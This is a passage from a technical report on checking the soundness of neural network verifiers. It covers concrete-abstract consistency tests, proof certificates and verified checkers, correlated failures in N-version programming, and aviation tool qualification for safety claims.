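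For the query f(x) ≥ 1.5, this tool returns unsat. That is the right verdict, so comparing it with other tools reveals nothing. Running the network on a few inputs does. The values in bold lie outside their intervals:

| | Claimed interval | x = 0.2 | x = 0.75 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | [0, 2] | 0.2 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Second neuron | [0, 0.5] | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| Output | [0.5, 1] | **0.2** | 0.75 | 1 |

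The bug would cause a false verdict on a different query, f(x) ≤ 0.25. The tool would return unsat because it computes the output to be at least 0.5, although x = 0.2 is a counterexample.

The run at x = 0.75 shows no error, and neither would a run at any other input between 0.5 and 1.5. If the tool can print its linear bounds, checking the neuron values against them is a stricter test. At x = 0.75, z is −0.25 and the second neuron outputs 0, but the faulty line gives an upper bound of −0.125. This check exposes the bug at every input in this range except x = 1.

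For a neuron in the first hidden layer, the tester can calculate which input in the box gives the largest value. It is the corner where each input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and each input with a negative weight is at its lower limit. An upper bound below the neuron's value at that corner is wrong. In deeper layers, bounds are usually loose, so a miscalculated bound may still contain every value that occurs.

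This test seems well suited to the average pooling bug that Zhou and colleagues found in auto_LiRPA. A few runs of a single pooling layer on a small input box might have exposed it.

The test can also raise false alarms. Rounding can push a value just outside a tight interval. After a verifier splits the problem, the bounds for each branch cover only the inputs in that branch, so the tester has to choose inputs from there. Some verifiers use the query's output condition to tighten bounds in earlier layers. In an example by Isac and colleagues, the condition that the output be at most 0.5 limits the neurons before it. Such bounds apply only to counterexamples, so an input that isn't a counterexample can violate them even when the verifier has no bug. The tester should switch this tightening off.

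Kaijie Liu and Yulei Sui apply the idea to verifiers in *Detecting Unsoundness in Neural Network Verifiers via Concrete-Abstract Consistency* (2026). Sui is also a developer of ACT. Ladner and colleagues cite the paper for a check in ACT's back end that compares sampled runs with the bounds from ACT's own analysis. ACT's penalties in the 2026 competition may have been for invalid counterexamples, which the check doesn't cover. The check also doesn't detect skipped branches or wrong answers from an external solver, because the bounds may all be correct in those cases.

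### Proving the bounding rules

A sampled run tests a bounding rule at one input, but it is also possible to prove a rule for all inputs. *ConstraintFlow* (2024) introduces a language for writing such rules and an automatic procedure for checking them. For a ReLU whose input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the usual upper line is

u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −1 and u = 1, this is the line (z + 1)/2 from the toy example. The procedure has to show that the line is at or above ReLU(z) for all l, u and z, a check that the faulty line z/2 would fail.

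*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) proves that any rule accepted by its procedure, ProveSound, is sound for every network within the procedure's size limits. If ProveSound rejects a rule, it returns values that describe a network on which the rule fails. The researchers tested ProveSound by putting random mistakes into the rules of existing verifiers. They replaced plus with minus, maximum with minimum, or a neuron's lower bound with its upper bound. ProveSound detected the mistakes for every operation, usually in less than a second for basic operations.

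These results apply to rules written in the ConstraintFlow language. A verifier with its own GPU version of the same rule may still have a bug, so running the network and comparing values remains useful. Sound rules also don't guarantee that the verifier examines every branch.

### What a proof of unsat contains

A proof-producing verifier records a proof for each safe verdict. For a ReLU network, the proof is a tree in which each internal node splits on whether one neuron is active or inactive. Within each branch, that neuron is linear, and after enough splits the remaining constraints contradict each other. Each leaf contains a certificate of that contradiction. If every leaf has a valid certificate and the branches cover all cases, no counterexample exists.

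The certificates rely on Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear constraints. Isac and colleagues write the constraints as equations AV = 0, where V is the list of variables, each with a lower and an upper limit. According to the lemma, exactly one of two things is true:

- some V within the limits satisfies all the equations
- there is a vector w, with one multiplier for each equation, such that wᵀAV is negative for every V within the limits.

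A solution would make the left-hand side of every equation 0, so any weighted sum of the left-hand sides would also be 0. If the weights w make that sum always negative, there is no solution, and w is the certificate.

Take the query 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 and f(x) ≥ 1.5. Since x is never negative, the first neuron outputs x. Let b be the output of the second neuron and y the output of the network. Then y = x − b, or

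x − b − y = 0.

The verifier splits on the second neuron.

In the inactive case, x ≤ 1 and b = 0, and the query requires y ≥ 1.5. Then x − b − y is at most 1 − 0 − 1.5 = −0.5. It can't be 0, so this leaf is contradictory, and the certificate is the single multiplier 1.

**Active.** Here b = x − 1, which gives a second equation, x − b − 1 = 0. With the multipliers 1 and −1, the weighted sum is

(x − b − y) − (x − b − 1) = 1 − y.

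Since y is at least 1.5, this is at most −0.5, and the leaf is contradictory too.

The proof consists of one split and the certificates (1) and (1, −1). A checker can confirm it with multiplication, addition and comparison, without information about how the verifier found the multipliers.

The multipliers don't have to be exact. With 1 and −0.999 in the active leaf, the weighted sum is 0.001x − 0.001b + 0.999 − y. Because x is at most 2 and b is at least 0, the sum is at most −0.499, which still proves the contradiction. A verifier can therefore search for multipliers in floating point, and rounding is a problem only when the contradiction holds by a very small margin.

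Suppose the query had been f(x) ≥ 0.8 and a faulty verifier had returned unsat. In the inactive leaf, the largest value with the multiplier 1 is 1 − 0 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the checker would reject the certificate. No other multiplier would work, because x = 0.9 is a solution. If the verifier had skipped the inactive branch, the checker would have detected the missing branch.

Real verifiers also tighten bounds during the search, and the proof has to justify each tighter bound. For example, a ReLU's input never exceeds its output, so a verifier that has shown the output is at most 5 can conclude that the input is also at most 5. A weighted sum of equations can't express this step, so the proof records it as a lemma, with a certificate for the output's bound and the name of the rule used. The checker accepts only rules from an agreed list.

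Lemmas can make a proof much shorter. For example, a ReLU's output is never below its input, so b ≥ x − 1 and therefore y = x − b ≤ 1. This contradicts y ≥ 1.5, so the proof needs no split.

### Producing and checking proofs with Marabou

Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou, which is built around a simplex solver. The simplex algorithm adds multiples of equations together, so Marabou can record the multipliers as it runs. A run may tighten bounds many thousands of times, and storing a separate proof for each change would waste a lot of memory. Marabou therefore stores only two vectors for each variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound, and updates them whenever a bound changes.

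The checker first confirms that the root of the tree matches the query, then works through the tree. At each split, it confirms that the branches cover both states of a neuron in the network and adds each branch's equations and limits. It also checks every lemma and certificate it reaches.

The test covered the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with four properties each. Marabou returned unsat for 113 of the 180 queries, and the proofs contained more than 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 per proof. The checker rejected 77 leaves. It accepted every leaf for 97 queries, and most of the other 16 had only a few failures.

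A rejected leaf has a wrong certificate, but it may still be contradictory. Isac and colleagues passed the 77 rejected leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver that uses more reliable arithmetic, and it returned unsat for each in under 20 seconds. So they found flawed certificates, probably caused by rounding, but no false unsat verdicts. It is sensible to use the fast verifier for most leaves and the slower solver for the few that need more precision. The verdicts on those 77 leaves then depend on cvc5, unless it supplies a proof that can be added to the tree.

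Producing the proofs added 5.7 per cent to the running time on average, and checking them took 66.5 per cent less time than solving the queries. The real overhead is probably higher, because Isac and colleagues had to switch off every part of Marabou that couldn't yet produce proofs except preprocessing, and the 5.7 per cent doesn't include the time those parts would have saved. Preprocessing ran before proof production began, so the proofs don't cover it. If preprocessing wrongly removed part of the input region, for example, the checker could accept a correct proof for the wrong region.

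The method also supports only piecewise-linear activation functions, such as ReLU and max pooling. A controller that uses tanh or sigmoid would need other certificates.

### Making proofs smaller

Many of the facts that a verifier records are not used in the final contradictions, so they can be removed to make the proof smaller. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports average reductions of 37 to 82 per cent in proof size and 30 to 88 per cent in checking time. Smaller proofs are easier to store, but if each extra split doubles the proof's size, a few more splits will cancel even the largest of these reductions.

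Proofs can also speed up the search. When a branch ends in a contradiction, its certificate shows which splits the contradiction depends on. The verifier can then skip any other branch that contains the same combination of splits. SAT solvers use this technique, called clause learning, and Isac and colleagues suggested it for neural networks. *PICID* (2025) develops a version for proof-producing verifiers. If it works well on large networks, producing proofs could save time overall.

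Another way to shorten a proof is to prove the property for a smaller network. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), Elboher, Isac and colleagues say that proofs limit verifiers to smaller problems because they take up a lot of memory and the verifier has to switch off optimisations that don't support them. One such optimisation is abstraction, which replaces the network with a simpler one whose outputs enclose the original's.

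Elboher and colleagues divide the proof into two parts. The first proves the property for the simpler network, and the second proves that the simpler network encloses the original. For the toy network, the constant function g(x) = 1 could serve as an upper abstraction on [0, 2]. The first part holds because g never reaches 1.5. The second part shows that f(x) ≤ g(x), which follows from ReLU(x − 1) ≥ x − 1. If the simpler network is too coarse to prove the property, the verifier refines it and tries again.

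This division lets different tools supply the two parts. The second part is essential because, without it, the verifier could prove a property of a network unrelated to the controller. Elboher and colleagues describe the framework as work in progress.

Proof production is also spreading beyond Marabou. Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer published *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* in 2026, and the NeuralSAT team lists it among the papers behind their tool. NeuralSAT's overall design is based on that of SMT solvers, for which proof production is well established.

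### Formally verified checkers

When a verifier produces a proof, the tester has to trust the proof checker instead of the verifier. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that this is an improvement because verifiers are usually too complex to verify, while a checker is small enough to be verified. However, Marabou's original checker is part of the same C++ program as the verifier and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make rounding errors of its own.

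For example, suppose the largest value at a leaf is

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 − 0.5 = 0.5.

This is positive, so the certificate is invalid. But a checker that adds from left to right in 32-bit arithmetic loses the 1, gets −0.5 and accepts the certificate. The same can happen in 64-bit arithmetic with larger numbers.

Imandra, which combines a functional programming language with a theorem prover, can help avoid this problem. It can calculate with exact fractions, and a developer can write a checker and prove theorems about it in the same system. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a checker, with formal guarantees, for Marabou's proofs.

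The checker's correctness proof includes the easier half of a version of Farkas' lemma, that a valid certificate rules out a solution. Soundness doesn't require the harder half, that every contradictory set of linear constraints has a certificate, because the checker would reject the proof if any leaf lacked one. That would be inconvenient, but it wouldn't make the checker accept a wrong verdict.

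Exact arithmetic is slower because the fractions can grow very long. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), which describes an earlier stage of the Imandra work, offers checking modes that trade reliability against speed. Cordeiro and colleagues suggest writing the same checking algorithm in several languages for the same reason. A tester could also run a fast floating-point checker on every leaf and repeat the calculation exactly wherever the largest value is close to 0. In the toy proof, both leaves give −0.5, so rounding could not change the result.

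If there were several independent checkers, they could also be tested against each other. This should be easier than differential testing of verifiers, because a checker must accept or reject a given certificate and does not need to return "unknown". If two exact checkers disagree on a leaf, the developers have only a very small calculation to investigate.

### What a proof leaves open

Even with a verified checker, the result depends on several things outside the proof:

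| What to trust | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The checker | the program, its compiler or the theorem prover contains a bug |
| The parser | the checker receives different equations or limits from those in the files |
| The specification | the query doesn't express the intended safety property |
| The deployed program | it rounds differently from the network in the proof |

A checker should read the original files with a separately written parser, rather than rely on a version that the verifier has already converted. Suppose the verifier reads f(x) ≥ 1 as f(x) > 1 on [0, 2]. The strict query is unsat, so the verifier can write a valid proof, although x = 1 is a counterexample to the query in the file. A checker that uses the same parser accepts the proof, but one with a separately written parser should find that the root of the tree doesn't match the query.

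No checker can detect a mistake in the specification. A proof for an intruder 90 million feet away may be correct, but it is no use if the engineer meant 1,500 feet. The trial queries for units and signs are therefore just as necessary for a verifier that produces proofs as for one that doesn't.

A Farkas certificate checked with exact fractions proves a property of the network in real arithmetic, so by itself it doesn't cover the deployed program. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) make the same objection to all the leading verifiers they know of. The query still needs a margin for rounding, and the certificate shows how large that margin can be. In the toy proof, the largest value in both leaves stays negative until the threshold falls to 1, so the same certificates would prove the stronger property that f stays below 1.4.

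### Why competitions don't require proofs yet

Ladner and colleagues write that requiring proofs of unsat is a longer-term goal for the verification competition. This requirement would remove the benefit of guessing unsat. But the best-performing tools use GPUs and linear bound propagation with branch and bound, and producing proofs is much harder for them than for Marabou on ACAS Xu.

For ReLU networks, linear bound propagation also adds up multiples of linear constraints, so its bounds can in principle be turned into certificates. In the toy network, choosing the slope α = 1 amounts to using b ≥ x − 1. The main difficulty is that the line for each unstable neuron depends on bounds for that neuron's input, which need their own justification. A full proof has to include all of these bounds and their justifications for every branch, while the verifier can discard them once it finishes a branch.

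The amount of data grows quickly with network size. An ACAS Xu network has 305 hidden and output neurons, each with an equation. At 8 bytes per multiplier, the certificate for one leaf takes about 2.4 kilobytes, and the certificates for 13,000 leaves take about 32 megabytes. For a network with a million neurons, each certificate takes 8 megabytes, and the same number of leaves would need about 100 gigabytes. Omitting zeros would reduce this, but larger networks often need more leaves. GPU tools process many branches at once, and saving every certificate would slow them down.

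GPU tools also tend to use 32-bit arithmetic, which makes certificates less accurate. Most would probably still pass an exact check, because a certificate can be valid even if its multipliers are slightly off. Certificates for narrow contradictions might fail, and the tool would then have to repair them or send the leaf to a slower solver. Tools that use Gurobi for part of a query would need a certificate for that part as well.

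Proofs of this form are often hardest to produce for the verdicts that most need them. For example, the method of Isac and colleagues doesn't apply to ACT's unconfirmed verdicts on vision transformers, because those networks use softmax, which isn't piecewise linear. However, proofs are already practical for a ReLU controller as small as ACAS Xu. An engineer could use a fast GPU tool during development, then run a proof-producing verifier on the final set of properties and use an exact checker on the results.

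## How much agreement supports a safety claim

When no verifier can produce a proof, a tester may end up with two or three unsat verdicts and no counterexample. These agreeing verdicts are better evidence than a single one, because tools with different algorithms tend to fail in different places. A flipped sign in a tool that propagates zonotopes, for example, doesn't affect one built around a simplex solver.

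But tools can be wrong together. They may rely on the same library or read the same faulty file, or their developers may have tested them on the same benchmarks and misunderstood an operator in the same way. These are common-cause errors, in which a single cause makes several supposedly separate components fail. The more often they happen, the less evidence a second verdict adds. Nobody has good figures on their frequency in verifiers, but software engineers studied the same question for ordinary programs in the 1980s.

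### N-version programming

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification. All the versions run on each input, and the system uses the output that most of them return. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, its best-known advocate, based the method on the conjecture that programmers who work independently will rarely make errors that coincide.

Knight and Leveson tested a precise form of this conjecture, that the failures of different versions are statistically independent, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program evaluated 15 geometric conditions and returned 241 true-or-false values, and a single wrong value counted as a failure. Each program first had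 to pass a different set of 200 test cases, so that the screening would not remove faults the programs had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million inputs, which imitated realistic use.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, the average failure rate was 0.0007 and the worst was 0.009. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). This actually happened 1,255 times. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently at the 99 per cent confidence level.

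Voting among three versions still reduced the average failure rate from about 0.0007 for a single program to 0.00004, a factor of about 17. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.0000015, because each of the three pairs would fail together with probability 0.0007². Assuming independence would therefore have understated the failure rate by a factor of more than 25.

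Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the screening. These had 429 coincident failures on a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but with independent failures the average would have fallen below one. However, 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed.

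Writing the programs in different languages did little to stop them from failing on the same inputs. Shape of Code counts between 424 and 426 coincident failures within each of the three languages, so nearly all of these inputs caused at least two programs to fail in every language. Ron and colleagues trace many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

A vote among three programs fails if two of them are wrong, but a comparison of three verifiers misses a false safe verdict only if none of them returns "sat". The disadvantage of comparing verifiers is that their wrong answers are more likely to match. Two missile programs that fail on the same input may return different sets of 241 values, which reveals that something is wrong, whereas two verifiers that wrongly report safety both return "unsat", even if they fail for unrelated reasons.

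### The replies to the experiment

Avizienis and his former students objected that the 1986 programs came from a casual classroom process, that the task was too small and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also reported different results from their own experiments. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had lower failure rates than any the UCLA group had published. They added that the group's latest study had not tested independence, because it counted identical faults rather than coincident failures.

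They also pointed to a NASA study of 20 programs developed by a method close to the one their critics recommended. Voting among three programs reduced the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002, but the study again rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. NASA's account, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, states that redundancy is effective only to the degree that design faults appear as independent failures.

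Many of the faults behind the coincident failures were in unrelated parts of the programs but caused failures on the same inputs. Two verifiers that share no code can therefore still fail together. More testing may not prevent this. Knight and Leveson cite a later study in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures, and they suggest that people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs. Verifier developers have a similar problem if they all test on the competition's benchmarks.

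### Why separate teams fail on the same queries

Eckhardt and Lee had published a model in 1985 that explains how this can happen without any contact between the teams. For verifiers, let θ be the probability that a newly written tool wrongly returns unsat for a particular unsafe query. If two teams work separately, both tools are wrong about that query with probability θ². Averaged over all unsafe queries, this gives

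average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If the tools erred independently, only the first term on the right would remain. The variance is zero only if every query is equally likely to mislead a tool, which is hardly realistic.

Suppose that 10 per cent of the unsafe queries are difficult, and that each tool gets a difficult query wrong with probability 0.1 but never gets the others wrong. Each tool then has an average error rate of 0.01. Both are wrong on the same query with probability 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, ten times the 0.0001 expected if their errors were independent across all unsafe queries. Queries with hidden counterexamples or thresholds close to the true limit are likely candidates for the difficult group.

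### An illustrative calculation

To see how much shared errors matter, suppose that a tool wrongly returns unsat for an unsafe query with probability 0.01, that 20 per cent of queries are unsafe, and that every tool proves every true property. Out of a million queries, 200,000 are unsafe, and one tool passes 2,000 of them along with all 800,000 safe ones. The probability that a query with a safe verdict is unsafe is therefore 2,000/802,000, or about 0.0025.

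Two tools with independent errors would both pass only 20 unsafe queries, which lowers the probability to 0.000025. If a tenth of each tool's errors instead have a cause that affects both tools, both pass 200 unsafe queries for that reason and about 16 more by coincidence, which raises the probability to about 0.00027.

| Tools returning unsat | Errors | Unsafe queries passed, per million queries | Probability that the query is unsafe |
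|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 2,000 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | independent | 20 | 0.000025 |
| 2 | a tenth have a common cause | 216 | 0.00027 |
| 3 | independent | 0.2 | 0.00000025 |
| 3 | a tenth have a cause common to all three | 200 | 0.00025 |
| any number | all have a common cause | 2,000 | 0.0025 |

If the tools share a tenth of their errors, adding a second tool reduces the risk about ninefold instead of a hundredfold, and adding a third hardly reduces it further.

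A safety claim usually depends on many properties. If it depends on 100, and errors occur independently from one property to the next, the chance that at least one property is false is about 22 per cent with one tool. With two tools, the chance is 2.7 per cent if a tenth of their errors have a common cause and 0.25 per cent if none do. But errors on one controller tend to cluster. If both tools mishandle one of its layers, many of the 100 verdicts may be wrong at once.

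Nobody has measured most of the inputs to this calculation:

- **The error rate of 0.01.** The competition's penalties can't supply it, because they include invalid counterexamples and leave out every false safe verdict that no other tool exposed.
- **The proportion of common errors.** The average pooling bug in auto_LiRPA, which affected both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, shows that it isn't zero.
- **The 20 per cent of unsafe queries.** For a new controller this is unknown. Running attacks first removes many unsafe queries, but those that remain are the ones most likely to mislead a verifier.

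The assumption that tools prove every true property is false, and this matters most for difficult queries. If a tool could prove only 1 per cent of the true properties, it would pass 8,000 safe queries along with the same 2,000 unsafe ones, so one safe verdict in five would be wrong. An unsat verdict therefore deserves more suspicion on a benchmark where tools prove few properties.

Testing can put a limit on the rate of joint errors, but it takes many queries. If two tools make no joint error on n randomly chosen unsafe queries, their joint error rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Supporting the figure of 0.0001 for independent tools would therefore take about 30,000 unsafe queries. The regular track of the 2026 competition had only 3,373 queries, including both safe and unsafe ones.

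Aviation software has the same problem on a larger scale. Knight and Leveson give the usual limit for critical aircraft systems as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Demonstrating that rate would take about three billion hours of failure-free testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independent failures at such low rates.

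### What current verifiers have in common

Since nobody can measure the common errors directly, a tester can at least look for their likely causes. The tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues collected for the 2026 competition reveal a good deal of overlap:

| In common | Tools |
|---|---|
| auto_LiRPA library | α,β-CROWN, SuperSimple |
| Gurobi solver | α,β-CROWN (some benchmarks), Bright, NeuralSAT, Vibecheck; optional for ACT and nnenum |
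| Star sets | NNV, n2v, nnenum, Vibecheck |
| Zonotopes | CORA, PyRAT, NNV, n2v, Vibecheck |
| MATLAB | CORA, NNV |
| JAX, a numerical library | Agate, Bright |
| Developers | NNV and n2v; nnenum and Vibecheck |
| ONNX and VNN-LIB files | all |

These overlaps are more serious when tools use the same library, because they then share its coding mistakes. When α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple both prove a query with bounds from auto_LiRPA, the second verdict adds little evidence to the first. Tools that implement the same method separately share only mistakes in the method itself or in how people understand it. Bright, for example, has its own code for bound propagation but takes the techniques from papers behind α,β-CROWN.

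n2v falls somewhere in between. The four people who develop NNV rewrote it in Python as n2v, and they could easily have carried a misunderstanding from one program to the other.

The shared parsers for VNN-LIB 2.0 reduce apparent disagreements, but they also make it more likely that several tools will misread a file in the same way. N-version programmers faced the same trade-off. Knight and Leveson criticise the UCLA group's 64-page specification for prescribing algorithms and intermediate values, which made outputs easier to compare but also made the programs more alike.

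AI coding assistants could become another common cause of errors across verifiers. The Vibecheck team wrote its verifier in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs from twelve language models on 224 problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Voting among three programs achieved only 43 per cent of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30 per cent when all the programs came from the same model. These were short contest problems, so the figures may not carry over to a verifier that developers spend months testing and correcting. But if several teams use the same assistant, a tester should not assume that their tools fail independently.

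The tool descriptions don't list every dependency. NeuralSAT's entry omits auto_LiRPA, although SoundnessBench exposed a bug in NeuralSAT that came from that library. A tester should therefore read each tool's dependency list and record which part of the tool produced the verdict. α,β-CROWN and CORA make a better pair than most, since their descriptions list no common library or solver and they compute bounds differently. Agreement with SobolBox adds little to a proof, because its safe verdicts come from sampling.

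### What agreement cannot test

Even tools with nothing in common start from the same question, and they may all answer it correctly while the controller is unsafe.

The specification may be wrong or incomplete. If engineers write a property for an intruder ahead but forget the one for an intruder approaching from behind, no verifier will report the omission. Donaldson considers careful review and testing of specifications more important than ever now that AI can write the proofs.

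The model of the physical system may be wrong. For example, suppose a toy plant is modelled as dx/dt = u, with the controller u = −x, a control period of 0.5 and x = 1 at the start. The state halves in each period, so every sound tool can prove that x never falls below 0 in the model. If the real actuator is 2.5 times as strong as the model assumes, x goes from 1 to −0.25 in the first period.

The query must also account for sensor error. Suppose the toy network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) must keep its command below 0.8 whenever the true state is between 0 and 0.7. All tools return unsat for the query 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.7 and f(x) ≥ 0.8. But if the sensor can read 0.2 too high, a true state of 0.7 can produce a reading of 0.9, and the command is then 0.9. The query should therefore cover all possible readings, from 0 to 0.9, which makes it sat.

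Finally, the deployed program can differ from the file that the tools verified. Someone may have installed an older network, or the conversion to ONNX may have changed a layer. Szász and colleagues showed that differences in rounding alone can make the program behave differently from the verified network.

A tester can deal with some of these problems by widening the query, for example to cover a range of sensor errors or actuator strengths. This helps only if the real values lie within the range, which the tester has to establish by measuring the hardware.

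### How much verifier bugs matter

Safety claims can fail in many other ways, so it is reasonable to ask whether bugs in verifiers deserve much attention. Donaldson sees a strong case for treating formal tools as critical software, because a defect can undermine the guarantees they are meant to provide. But in a footnote he expresses doubts about how dangerous such bugs really are, and mentions a debate on the subject at a recent seminar.

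The footnote doesn't give his reasons, but there is a good argument for his doubt. A false unsat leads to an accident only if attacks and simulations miss the counterexample, the controller encounters that situation in service, and every backup fails. SoundnessBench exposed false proofs by Marabou, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, all on networks built to test verifiers.

But multiplying small probabilities for each of these conditions would be a mistake, because they are not independent either. If attacks miss a counterexample, simulations will probably miss it too. A bug in a popular verifier can also affect every controller that engineers check with it.

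A bug that causes a false alarm can also cause a false proof. Donaldson's group found commercial hardware checkers that failed to prove two equivalent designs equivalent, which is only a false alarm. The counterexample often revealed the wrong value that the checker had computed. When the researchers asked the checker to prove that the design produced this wrong value, it often did. The same could happen in a neural network verifier, so a tester should investigate false sat verdicts even when they seem harmless.

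How much a verifier bug matters therefore depends on what testing the verdict replaces. A false unsat removes little protection if engineers run the same simulations and flight tests as before, but if they cancel tests because of the verdict, the safety case relies partly on the verifier.

### What aviation guidance asks of tools

Aviation guidance makes the same distinction. DO-178C is the main guidance for airborne software, and its companion DO-330 covers the tools that engineers use to develop and check that software. If a tool eliminates, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output separately, it needs qualification, which is documented evidence that the tool is fit for its purpose in the project.

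DO-330 has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. A code generator may need TQL-1 because it can insert an error into the aircraft's software, while a verifier can only fail to detect one. If the applicant uses the verifier only to automate a check, it needs TQL-5. If the applicant also uses its verdicts to justify leaving out other activities, it needs TQL-4 for software whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

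At TQL-5, the applicant mainly has to state what the tool must do in the project and show that it does so. TQL-4 adds demands on how the developers specified and built the tool, which could be hard for a research program to meet. DO-333, a supplement on formal methods, also requires the applicant to justify the claim that the method is sound.

Differential testing can provide part of this evidence, especially with queries whose answers are known, but agreement between two unqualified tools does not replace qualification. DO-178C gives some credit for dissimilar tools. When a project uses several dissimilar versions of the airborne software, the applicant may modify the qualification of development tools that come from different developers and have different designs. This provision covers tools that produce software, so it does not apply to two verifiers that check the same network. An applicant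 could argue that the second verifier checks the first one's output, but the certification authority would have to accept the argument, and any components the verifiers share would weaken it.

DO-330 also discusses using a qualified tool to check the output of an unqualified one. This suits verifiers that produce proofs, since the applicant could qualify the small proof checker instead of the verifier.

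These documents date from 2011 and contain no guidance specific to neural networks. A 2023 report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace, Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA), examines formal methods for learned systems. Learning assurance is EASA's term for the evidence that a trained model behaves as intended. The report's case study is a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a bearing, and the properties include stability under small changes to the input. The verification competition has a benchmark for the same kind of task, with three networks and 62 queries. A maintenance estimate is an easier case than a controller, because people have time to question it before anything fails.

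### What a tester can claim

Suppose two tools return unsat for every query in a project, and neither returned a false unsat on 300 unsafe test queries. If the test queries are representative of the unsafe queries that matter, each tool's rate of false safe verdicts is below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The upper bound on the rate at which both tools are wrong on the same query is also about 1 per cent. Squaring that figure to get 0.01 per cent would assume that the tools' errors are independent, which the test did not establish.

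The tester should therefore avoid the phrase "independently verified", and should not give a probability that the controller is safe. Queries on which one tool returned unknown do not count as agreement. If anyone retrains the network or changes a tool, the tester has to repeat the runs before making the claim again. After a clean comparison, a defensible statement could read:

> Verifiers A and B, in the versions and settings listed, both returned unsat for all 60 queries on the attached network file. The queries describe violations of the 12 listed properties and allow for a sensor error of 2 per cent. Separate attacks found no counterexample. The verifiers use different bounding methods and share no solver, but the same front end generated their queries. With attacks switched off, neither returned unsat for any of 300 similar queries that have known counterexamples. The verdicts apply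 to the network in real arithmetic, with a margin of 0.001 for rounding. They do not show that the properties are sufficient, that the aircraft model is accurate or that the installed program matches the network file, which separate reports address.
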